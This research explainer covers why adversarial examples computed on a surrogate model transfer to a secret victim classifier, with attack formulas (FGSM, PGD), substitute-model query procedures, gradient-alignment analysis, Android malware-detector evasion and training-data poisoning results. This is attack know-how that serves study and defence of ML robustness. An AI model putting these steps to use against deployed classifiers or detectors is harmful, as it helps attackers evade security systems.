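# Why attacks built on a surrogate model can come close to white-box success

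## What a surrogate attack is and what "close to white-box" means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, if a faint, carefully computed pattern is added to a photograph of a stop sign, a person still sees a stop sign, but an image classifier may label it a yield sign. Such patterns are easiest to find with access to the model's parameters, because these determine which small change increases the model's error most. Companies often keep the parameters secret, but an attacker can try to attack the model anyway by training a similar one, computing adversarial examples on it, and sending them to the target. The attacker's model is called the surrogate, and the target is called the victim. An adversarial example computed on one model transfers if it also causes an error in another.

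According to one argument, surrogate attacks do almost as well as attacks with full access when the surrogate and the target model learn from the same data distribution (the same underlying source of examples) and both generalise well, meaning they make few errors on examples they did not train on. The argument matters to anyone who relies on keeping a model secret as a defence. Whether it is right depends a good deal on what "almost as well" means and what the attacker knows.

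### Perturbations and gradients

Take an image x with the correct label y, and let δ be the change the attacker adds. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the model has to give one particular wrong answer. With no limit on δ the attacker could simply paste in a different picture, so researchers fix a perturbation budget ε and require

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖ₚ is a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, note that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets usually lead to a slight blur over the whole image, whereas an ℓ1 budget leads to a few strongly altered pixels that look like salt-and-pepper noise. The same ε means quite different things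 in different norms. A common setting today is ℓ∞ with ε = 16/255, so that no colour value moves by more than 16 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use it throughout their benchmark of transfer attacks.

Within the budget, the attacker looks for the δ that raises the model's loss the most. The loss L(θ, x, y) is the number that training pushes down, and it is high when a model with parameters θ gives the correct label y a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, lists for every pixel how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

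x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no other ℓ∞ attack with the same ε could increase it more.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a crude step works mostly with arithmetic. In a linear model with n weights of average absolute size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the output moves by 196m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the output by about 7m if the weights were of similar size. On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

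Neural networks are only roughly linear, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. FGSM is a single step with α = ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from random points inside the budget. Without the random start, the procedure is called iterative FGSM. They restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that PGD comes close to the strongest attack possible using only gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*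 (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

### The attack in order

Both formulas use θ, and an attacker with full access plugs in the victim's parameters. A surrogate attacker instead collects labelled examples of the victim's task, ideally from the same distribution as the victim's training data, and trains a surrogate model on them. Downloading a public model that already does the task also works. The attacker then runs FGSM, PGD or some refinement on the surrogate, whose parameters the attacker has, and sends the resulting x′ to the victim. In the strict version, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes, the attacker makes no queries to the victim while computing x′.

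In one experiment, Demontis and colleagues kept the surrogate models strictly separate from the victim models. They trained the victims to tell handwritten 8s from 9s on 5,900 images, then trained the surrogates for the same task on 5,900 different images, without using any of the victims' outputs.

A different kind of attack often goes under the same name. If the attacker can query the victim, the victim's answers can serve as training labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, call the resulting model a substitute and build it in rounds:

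1. Collect a handful of inputs, for instance 150 images of digits.
2. Ask the victim to label them and train the substitute on its answers.
3. Shift a copy of each input a little in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest, which doubles the collection.
4. Go back to the second step with the larger collection.

The shifted copies probe the places where the victim's answer may be about to switch. After six rounds against a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, the substitute was right on only 81.20% of ordinary test images, while the victim's accuracy was 94.97%. Even so, the victim misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples computed on the substitute with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A substitute that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad was right only 67.00% of the time, but the victim still misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. The procedure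 was designed to copy the victim's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another, rather than to produce a good classifier.

According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), querying the victim means that the two models are "systematically driven to have a high amount of transfer". With an independently trained surrogate, the attacker relies "somewhat on luck" (Goodfellow, 2018, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*). The argument about shared data concerns independent surrogates. A substitute's high success rate is weak evidence for that argument, since the victim's own answers contributed to that success.

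### What the attacker knows

The term "black box" is broad, and Goodfellow complains that papers use it inconsistently. *Wild Patterns* (2017) and Demontis and colleagues describe the attacker's knowledge more exactly by splitting it into four items: the training data, the input features (for images, the pixels), the learning algorithm (including the kind of model), and the parameters that training produced.

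| Setting | Training data | Input features | Learning algorithm | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known |
| Grey-box, typical case | unknown | known | known | unknown |
| Black-box with a surrogate | unknown, replaced by the attacker's own sample | known | unknown | unknown |

Grey-box covers any partial knowledge. The table's grey-box row follows *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021), but an attacker who knows the training set and not the architecture is also grey-box. The black-box row follows the definition that Demontis and colleagues adopt. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, treats permission to query the victim as a separate dimension.

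The attacker in the shared-data argument knows the features but not the parameters, and may or may not know the architecture. This attacker's major advantage is being able to draw another sample from the distribution that produced the victim's training set. Suya and colleagues put this in the same category as having the training set itself. They also doubt that many real attackers have such access, because large amounts of roughly similar data are easy to find on the internet, but samples from a company's private training distribution are not.

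### Relative success

We can measure how close a surrogate attack comes to a white-box attack by dividing the surrogate attack's success rate by the white-box attack's. Suppose a white-box attack fools a victim on 90% of a set of inputs, and a surrogate attack with the same budget fools it on 81% of the same inputs. The surrogate attack's relative success is 81/90 = 0.9. The ratio can be just as high when the victim is hard to fool. If the white-box attack succeeds only 30% of the time against a well-defended victim and the surrogate attack succeeds 27% of the time, the relative success is also 0.9.

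The literature often reports a different ratio, with performance on the surrogate in the denominator. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), for example, describes transfer as performance on the new model compared with performance on the source model. That ratio measures how much less effective an adversarial example becomes when it is moved from one model to another. It equals relative success only if the surrogate and the victim are equally easy to attack with full access.

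The result also depends heavily on the attack, even when the surrogate and target stay the same. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, iterative FGSM computed on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images but VGG-16, an older network, on only 36.5%. If an attack with full access to VGG-16 would also succeed on nearly 100% of images, which seems likely for an undefended network at this budget, the relative success is under 0.4. OPS, the strongest method in their comparison of attacks that transform the input, computes its gradients over many random transformations and perturbations of the image. Using the same surrogate, it fooled VGG-16 on 98.8% of images, and its success rate across all seven of the other undefended models was between 90.6% and 98.8%.

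A weak white-box attack also makes the surrogate look better than it is, so the denominator should come from the strongest attack available. In that benchmark, single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on just 49.2% of images, while the same perturbed images fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time. Using single-step FGSM as the white-box reference could easily produce ratios above 1.

Then there are the inputs that the victim gets wrong before anyone attacks it. Let c be their share, and let w and s be the white-box and surrogate success rates on the remaining inputs. If the inputs that start out wrong stay wrong, counting all of them as successes turns the ratio s/w into

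(c + (1 − c)s) / (c + (1 − c)w)

Adding the same amount to the numerator and denominator pulls the ratio towards 1 whenever s is below w. With c = 0.2, w = 0.9 and s = 0.81, the ratio rises from 0.90 to 0.92, which is tolerable. But when s = 0, meaning the surrogate attack never fools the victim, it rises from 0 to 0.2/0.92, or about 0.22.

Suya and colleagues report that black-box evaluations generally consider only inputs that the victim already classified correctly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) is stricter and keeps only inputs that every surrogate and every target classifies correctly. The MetaMind figure of 84.24% includes all 10,000 test images, without this filter. The victim was about 95% accurate, so the effect on the figure is small. If all its original errors persisted, the success rate on the other images would be roughly 83%.

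Even a carefully measured ratio applies only to the surrogate, attack and victim used to measure it. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 detectors of faked images, and concludes that a low success rate from one surrogate can hide weaknesses that another exposes. The ratio is also an average over inputs, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed.

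### How researchers found and first explained transfer

Surrogates are about as old as gradient attacks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files at several levels of attacker knowledge. In the limited-knowledge case, the surrogate's dataset was a fifth the size of the detector's training set. The attacks on support vector machines, a type of classifier older than deep learning, were still highly successful, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*.

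In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that perturbations made to fool one neural network can also fool others. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained networks on each half, all with a test error of about 2%. Then they searched for the smallest perturbations that would fool one network every time, and tested the perturbed images on networks trained on the other half. Those networks misclassified between 5.1% and 8.2% of the images. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations by roughly two thirds, the error rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of the same size left it below 3%.

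The effect was clearly real but far short of white-box success, which was 100% by construction. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the method, because a smallest-possible perturbation stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary and will not fool a victim whose boundary lies slightly further out.

Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suggested that adversarial examples might be rare pockets scattered densely through the input space. Transfer would then be puzzling, because two separately trained networks would need to have the same pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the direction of a perturbation matters far more than the exact point in input space. In their view, networks behave much like linear classifiers, and a linear classifier learns similar weights from different subsets of the data because learning algorithms generalise. Similar weights then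 produce similar adversarial directions, an idea that the shared-data argument later developed.

Their test gave suggestive evidence for it. They computed adversarial examples on a deep network and looked at the ones that a second model also got wrong. The second model made the same mistake as the deep network in 84.6% of these cases when it was a linear classifier, and in 54.3% when it was strongly non-linear. They added that linearity does not account for all the errors that transfer.

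Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) ran something close to a direct test in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They split MNIST into five separate subsets of 10,000 images, trained one model of each type on every subset, and tuned the attacks until each model misclassified nearly all of the adversarial examples computed on it. Because white-box success was nearly complete, the transfer rates roughly measure success relative to a white-box attack. These rates exceeded 94% for every pair of logistic regression models, which are linear, but were as low as 49% between neural networks.

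### The claim as a chain

Spelled out, the claim that a surrogate attack comes close to white-box success has six parts:

1. The surrogate's training data come from the same distribution as the victim's.
2. Both models have a low error rate on new data from that distribution.
3. Both therefore rely on many of the same features, including non-robust ones, which predict the label on ordinary data but which a small perturbation can reverse.
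4. Their decision boundaries therefore run close together around ordinary inputs.
5. Their input gradients point in similar directions, so that the cosine of the angle between them, the gradient alignment R, is high.
6. A perturbation computed on the surrogate therefore fools the victim nearly as often as one computed on the victim itself, and relative success is near 1.

The first two are conditions that an attacker can try to arrange. The rest are claims about what training does, and the argument depends mostly on the step from low test error to shared features and nearby boundaries. Test error measures only a model's answers on ordinary inputs. Two classifiers could agree on every test image and still disagree on inputs a short distance away, where adversarial examples are. The neural networks in the five-subset experiment learned from the same distribution, yet for at least one pair of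 them, about half of the adversarial examples failed to transfer.

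## How much of a white-box attack survives when the gradient comes from another model

Even when a surrogate's input gradient points in roughly the same direction as the victim's, an attacker who follows it wastes part of the perturbation budget on changes that do nothing to the victim. Demontis and colleagues calculated how much is wasted. Their calculation concerns the last step of the chain, from aligned gradients to a fooled victim. With a little geometry added, it also explains how a surrogate attack can be several times less efficient than a white-box attack and still succeed almost as often.

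### The loss increase, step by step

Write g for the victim's input gradient at an image x, and ĝ for the surrogate's. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·g

The dot product δ·g multiplies the change in each pixel by the gradient at that pixel and adds up the results. The attacker cannot compute g, and so chooses the δ that raises the surrogate's loss the most, which means making δ·ĝ as large as possible. Under an ℓ2 budget the best choice points along ĝ and uses the whole budget:

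δ̂ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂

If the attacker sends this perturbation to the victim, the victim's loss rises by

δ̂·g = ε (ĝ·g) / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · R · ‖g‖₂

The last step holds because the gradient alignment R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, ĝ·g / (‖ĝ‖₂‖g‖₂). An attacker with full access would move along g and raise the loss by ε‖g‖₂, so the ratio of the surrogate attack's increase to the white-box attack's is R. With R = 0.25, the surrogate attack raises the victim's loss a quarter as much as the white-box attack does. With a negative R, it lowers the loss. Only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters, because its length cancels out.

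Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best perturbation for the surrogate is the FGSM step, δ̂ = ε · sign(ĝ). Every pixel at which the two gradients have the same sign adds ε|gᵢ| to the victim's loss, and every pixel at which they have opposite signs subtracts the same amount. The white-box attack gets all the signs right and gains ε‖g‖₁. If q is the share of ‖g‖₁ that lies on pixels with matching signs, the ratio of the surrogate increase to the white-box increase is

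q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Random guessing gives q of about 50% and a ratio near 0. A ratio of 0.25 requires q = 62.5%. The surrogate can get many signs wrong without lowering the ratio much, provided the victim's gradient is small at those pixels.

An ℓ1 budget is the riskiest for the attacker because the linear calculation puts the change on the few pixels where the surrogate's gradient is largest. The attack's success then depends heavily on whether the target's gradient is also large at those pixels.

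### Gradient size, alignment and loss variance

Demontis and colleagues turn this analysis into three measures. The first is the size of the victim's gradient, S, which they measure in the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget, the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ budget, and the ℓ∞ norm for an ℓ1 budget. To a first approximation, S caps what any attack can achieve, however good the surrogate. Regularisation, a training penalty that discourages large weights, tends to reduce S. In their conference slides, a weakly regularised support vector machine (SVM) has a gradient size of 0.16, and a more strongly regularised one of the same kind has 0.08. In their tests on digits, a white-box attack with ε = 1 gave the first SVM an error rate of 17% and the second 10%.

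Using gradient size to compare how vulnerable models are works only when the models share a learning algorithm. Among the digit classifiers, a weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients, yet white-box attacks fooled two other linear models more often.

R is the second measure, and it belongs to a pair of models. The third, V, belongs to the surrogate alone. It is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given attack point when the attacker redraws the training set from the same distribution and trains again:

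V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

Here ℓ̂ is the surrogate's loss and E is the average over training sets. V matters, although it does not appear in the formula for the loss increase, because an attack of many steps climbs the surrogate's loss towards a peak. If the peak moves whenever the training set changes, it probably reflects quirks of one sample, and a victim trained on another sample is unlikely to have a peak in the same place. Demontis and colleagues estimated V from ten training sets per surrogate and found that, for a given learning algorithm, attacks built on lower-variance surrogates transferred better. Later work has complicated the advice to prefer smooth surrogates.

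V is also the only one of the three that a real attacker can measure, by resampling the surrogate's data. S and R both require the victim's gradient.

### From a smaller loss increase to a fooled victim

When the loss rises only a quarter as much, the number of errors does not necessarily fall to a quarter. An attack succeeds once the victim's answer becomes wrong, and raising the loss further does not help the attacker.

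The simplest case is a victim with a flat decision boundary, at an ℓ2 distance m from the input. The white-box attack heads straight for the boundary and crosses it if ε ≥ m. The surrogate attack sets off at an angle, so that a step of length ε brings it only εR closer. It crosses if

ε ≥ m / R

Now let ε = 8 and R = 0.25. The surrogate attack reaches every boundary within a distance of 8 × 0.25 = 2, and the white-box attack reaches every boundary within 8. If 95% of inputs lie within 2 of the boundary and nearly all lie within 8, the surrogate attack succeeds 95% of the time and the white-box attack about 100% of the time. Most inputs require far less than the full budget, so relative success is about 0.95 even though the surrogate attack wastes three quarters of its budget.

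More generally, let F(m) be the share of inputs whose boundary lies within distance m. Then, if R is the same for every input,

relative success = F(Rε) / F(ε)

If the distances are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum M, relative success equals R for any budget below M. Above M it rises in proportion to ε, reaching 1 at ε = M/R. If very few inputs lie close to the boundary, relative success at small budgets can be lower than R. In the example above, cutting ε to 2 would leave the white-box success rate at 95%, but the surrogate attack would reach only the inputs within 0.5 of the boundary. A claim that surrogate attacks come close to white-box success is therefore hard to interpret without the budget.

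Minimum-size adversarial examples change the input just enough to fool the surrogate, which leaves no margin for differences in the target model, so Demontis and colleagues instead used the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest early evidence on how attacks transfer between large networks. It tested five classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted adversarial examples with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale fooled the other classifiers on between 61% and 95% of the images, even though the input gradients of different classifiers were almost at right angles to each other. With changes of 1.2 to 1.6,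 they fooled the other classifiers on between 0% and 16%. At both sizes, every example fooled the classifier used to compute it, so relative success fell while white-box success stayed at 100%.

Liu and colleagues also tried a single step along the surrogate's gradient, which is the perturbation δ̂ in the derivation. With a root-mean-square change of about 23.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale, it fooled the other classifiers on 75% to 93% of the images and the surrogate itself on 95% to 99%. These perturbations were very large, since the common ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 allows no pixel to change by more than 16 on that scale. Random noise of about the same size fooled the classifiers on only 14% to 33% of the images, so size alone does not explain the result.

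### When a small R is still large

Random noise does so badly because almost all of it is perpendicular to the target model's gradient. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a typical size of about 1/√d. That is 0.036 for a digit image with 784 pixels and 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values.

An R of 0.25 on such a colour image is therefore nearly 100 times the chance value. In the flat-boundary example with ε = 8, a random perturbation would typically move the input about 0.02 towards or away from the boundary, while the surrogate attack would move it 2 towards the boundary. Even an R of 0.02, which could reasonably be called "almost orthogonal", is about eight times the chance value and would move the input 0.16 towards the boundary.

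The chance value of 1/√d assumes that the gradients are equally likely to point in any direction. Real gradients are often similar at neighbouring pixels or concentrated in part of the image, which leaves fewer independent directions and makes a moderate cosine more likely by chance. It is therefore best to treat 1/√d as a floor for the cosine expected by chance.

### The handwritten-digit tests

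Demontis and colleagues tested their analysis on the 8s and 9s described earlier, with separate sets of 5,900 training images for victims and surrogates. They used linear SVMs, SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (linear models fitted by least squares) and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. They trained each kind with weaker and with stronger regularisation, and repeated the experiments on ten random splits of the data. Before any attack, the victims misclassified between 1% and 3% of the test digits.

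The table gives the error rate of one victim, a neural network without regularisation, under ℓ2 attacks from several sources. In the last column, the surrogates were trained on 1,180 images, a fifth of their usual training data.

| Source of the gradient | R | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 2, a fifth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself (white-box) | 1 | 31% | 90% | 100% | – |
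| Neural network, regularised | 0.68 | 13% | 67% | 100% | 56% |
| Linear SVM, strongly regularised | 0.67 | 13% | 68% | 100% | 63% |
| Neural network, unregularised | 0.65 | 11% | 60% | 100% | 54% |
| Linear SVM, weakly regularised | 0.28 | 3% | 12% | 71% | 37% |
| Ridge classifier, weakly regularised | 0.21 | 3% | 8% | 57% | 7% |

For the regularised neural network, the ratio of surrogate error to white-box error rises from 0.42 at ε = 1 to 0.74 at ε = 2 and 1 at ε = 5, while R stays at 0.68. This rise from below R to above it is consistent with the flat-boundary calculation.

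The calculation also predicts that attacks with the same εR should cause similar error rates. The weakly regularised SVM with ε = 5 has εR = 1.40 and causes a 71% error rate, and the strongly regularised SVM with ε = 2 has εR = 1.34 and causes 68%. But the rule is far from exact. The ridge classifier with ε = 5 has εR = 1.05 and causes a 57% error rate, whereas the white-box attack with ε = 1 causes only 31%. Some disagreement is expected because R is an average over test images and the victim is not linear.

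Across all pairs of models with gradients, the correlation between R and the ratio of black-box to white-box error at ε = 1 was 0.91. R correlated even more strongly, at 0.99, with the similarity between the surrogate and white-box perturbations at ε = 5. R therefore ranks pairs of models well, but it is not an estimate of relative success, which varies with the budget.

With a fifth of the data, the better surrogates lost between 5 and 11 percentage points at ε = 2. At ε = 5, the regularised network and the strongly regularised SVM still fooled the victim at least 99% of the time. Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker can succeed with a small amount of similar data and almost no knowledge of the model. The weakly regularised SVM, however, became a much better surrogate with less data, going from 12% to 37%. A likely reason is that the same regularisation penalty carries more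 weight when there are fewer examples to fit, which makes the model smoother.

The tests also suggest a limit to the shared-data argument, since low test error on data from the same distribution was evidently not enough to align the gradients. Two weakly regularised linear SVMs, each with about 3% test error and trained on separate samples from the same distribution, had an R of 0.14. That is about four times the chance value, but at ε = 1 adversarial examples made on one SVM gave the other an error rate of only 9%, compared with 96% for the white-box attack. For two strongly regularised SVMs with about 2% test error, R was 0.88, and the error rates were 14% for the surrogate attack and 19% for the white-box attack. Regularisation made the victim much more robust to the white-box attack and brought the surrogate attack much closer to the white-box one.

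Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, have no gradient, so Demontis and colleagues used them only as targets. Even at ε = 1, the forests misclassified 43% to 54% of transferred examples. They found a tree that decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

### Android malware

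The second test used Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app becomes a list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests, and the researchers kept the 5,000 most informative features. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any, because removing them might break the malware. An attack succeeded if a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% let the app through. Without an attack, the detectors missed between 5% and 13% of malicious apps.

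The unregularised victim was again a neural network, and the surrogate was a regularised one, with R = 0.46. With 5 added features, the surrogate attack evaded detection 27% of the time, against 57% for the white-box attack. These rates rose to 58% and 83% with 10 features, and to 89% and 100% with 30. As with the digits, the gap narrowed as the budget grew.

Attacks built on the same surrogate rarely worked against a weakly regularised ridge classifier. With 30 added features, they evaded detection only 13% of the time, and the classifier missed 8% of malicious apps even without an attack. The white-box attack succeeded every time. A larger budget helps only if the surrogate's direction is good enough, and R for this pair was 0.03, roughly twice the chance value in 5,000 dimensions, even though both models had learned the same task from the same collection of apps.

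Across all pairs, the correlation between R and the black-box to white-box ratio was 0.69, weaker than for digits. Random forests had been very fragile on digits but were among the hardest models to evade with malware. Even with 30 added features, at most 15% of the malware got past them. An ℓ1 attack changes few features, and most of the trees in a forest may not use them.

### Surrogate attacks that beat white-box ones

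In practice, some surrogate attacks beat the white-box attack, although the linear calculation rules this out because R cannot exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues found clear cases in poisoning, where the attacker inserts harmful examples into the training data instead of altering the inputs to a finished model. To compute the poison, the attacker has to work out how the trained model would change as each inserted example changes, which makes the search difficult.

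Digit classifiers were trained on 500 images plus up to 125 poisoned ones, a fifth of the resulting training set. Poison computed with full access to a weakly regularised linear SVM raised its test error to 34%. Poison computed on a strongly regularised ridge classifier raised the same SVM's error to 41%, 1.2 times the white-box error. For a strongly regularised linear SVM, white-box poison produced an error of 9%, while poison from a strongly regularised logistic regression produced 26%.

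Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the white-box search getting stuck. Gradient methods climb to a nearby peak of the attacker's objective, and that peak may be low. A smoother surrogate has fewer minor peaks, so following its gradient can lead to a point where the victim's error is higher than at any point the white-box search found. A ratio above 1 therefore indicates a weak white-box attack, since an attacker with full access could always copy the surrogate attack.

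R predicted these ratios poorly, with a correlation of only 0.31 on both digits and a face-recognition task. For attacks on already trained models, when the classifier was not linear, Demontis and colleagues also started the search from a second point, based on an example of the opposite class, which reduced the risk of getting stuck.

### Where the linear picture fails

The derivation assumes that the victim's gradient stays the same over the whole perturbation. If the loss is curved, the first correction to the linear estimate can be as large as σε²/2, where σ is the greatest curvature in any direction. The surrogate's gain, εR‖g‖₂, grows in proportion to ε, while the correction grows with ε². The linear estimate guarantees a rise in the victim's loss only if

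ε < 2R‖g‖₂ / σ

A low R shrinks this safe range and also forces the attacker to use a large budget. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) includes the same σε²/2 term in a lower bound on the probability that an adversarial example fools both models. The bound also depends on the two models' ordinary error rates and on the lowest gradient similarity anywhere in the data distribution. Because it uses the lowest similarity, a few inputs where the gradients disagree can make the bound uninformative, even if the average alignment is high.

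Ordinary image classifiers have severe curvature. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, added random noise of at most 1/255 per pixel to ImageNet images and measured the cosine between the gradients before and after. The average was 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.36 for Swin-B, a newer type of network. The attack budget in their ImageNet tests was 16 times the maximum noise, so a value of R measured at the original image describes the first small step of an attack but may be a poor guide to the tenth. For most of the adversarially trained models they tested, the cosine was 0.98 or higher, so the linear approximation should hold over a longer distance.

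Jiang and Chen then tested whether alignment could predict which images would change outcome when they added random resizing to an attack. The change in alignment at the original image did not predict this in any of eight surrogate–victim pairs. The average alignment over the attack's ten steps did so significantly in all eight, but only modestly, with a median correlation of 0.22. This gives the basic idea some support, provided that alignment is measured along the attack's path.

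The formula also fails when the victim has masked gradients, which are close to zero or erratic even though a decision boundary is nearby. For example, a classifier can become so confident that small changes to the input barely affect its loss. S is then tiny, so the formula predicts that every attack will fail, and a white-box attack that relies on the gradient may fail too. A surrogate without this flat region can still supply a good direction, and its adversarial examples may easily cross the victim's boundary. Relative success can then be far above 1 because the white-box attack it is measured against failed.

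Studies from 2026 found weaker links between alignment and transfer than the digit tests did. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, on radar signal classifiers, the attack with the best gradient alignment for most of its run transferred less well than a less aligned one. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, the rank correlation between alignment and damage was 0.20, with a p-value of 0.70. This second result is weak evidence either way, because these figures imply only about six pairs of models and the study attributes the result to a flaw in how it fitted its surrogate.

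*FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models of the fly's visual system with six convolutional networks. At a fixed budget, 61% of attacks transferred between fly models, whose gradients had an average cosine of 0.14, and 50% transferred between convolutional networks of the same size, whose average cosine was −0.08. A negative R should lower the victim's loss, so the linear formula cannot account for the second result. That result rests on only 24 outcomes, however, and when the researchers scaled the perturbations to each surrogate separately, 29% of attacks transferred between convolutional networks and 15% between fly models.

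The cosine may be part of the problem for victims with strong defences. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out that the cosine treats every pixel as an active contributor, while robust classifiers have gradients close to zero over much of the image. The study instead maps which pixels an attacker can use and compares models using those maps.

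## Why models trained on the same distribution rely on the same fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why two models trained separately on different examples might have similar input gradients. In their account, ordinary datasets contain non-robust features, which are predictive but fragile. Any model trained for accuracy on such data learns them, so a perturbation that reverses one of these features for the surrogate tends to reverse it for the victim too.

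### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an image is. They scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and for simplicity they consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Writing E for the average over the data distribution, they define three terms:

- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it correlates with the correct label.
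- It is robustly useful if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. The feature still correlates with the label after an attacker has done the worst to every input.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

A fragile feature can predict the label better than a robust one. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, the measurement x₁ equals y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and x₂ equals 0.1y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of x₁ matches the label 84% of the time, and the sign of x₂ matches it 98% of the time. If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.2, these rates fall to 79% for x₁ and 2% for x₂. After scaling, the correlation with the label falls from 0.71 to 0.57 for x₁ and from 0.89 to −0.89 for x₂.

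Ordinary training does not discourage reliance on x₂. The loss goes down whenever the model uses a pattern that correlates with the label, whether or not a person could see that pattern or an attacker could reverse it. In this example, the most accurate linear classifier gives x₂ 40 times the weight of x₁. Adversarial training, by contrast, computes the loss on perturbed inputs, where relying on x₂ increases it.

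The correlation between x₂ and the label is a property of the distribution, so two independent samples of reasonable size will both contain it. If adversarial examples come from patterns like this, which do predict the label, a model can have low test error and still be vulnerable, and models trained on different samples can share the same weaknesses. If they came from overfitting instead, a model that generalised better should have fewer of them, and models trained on different samples should have different ones.

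### Learning from images with the wrong labels

All this depends on whether real datasets contain such features and whether standard attacks exploit them. Ilyas and colleagues tested both with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the normal training images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list, so that all dogs become frogs. (The random choice occasionally lands on the right class.)
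3. Use PGD to perturb the image until the network gives the target class, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels. The second network still did much better than chance on normal images, which it could not have done if it had learned only quirks of the first network. The researchers repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs in nine classes, with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

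| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed-rule labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Chance | 10% | 11% |

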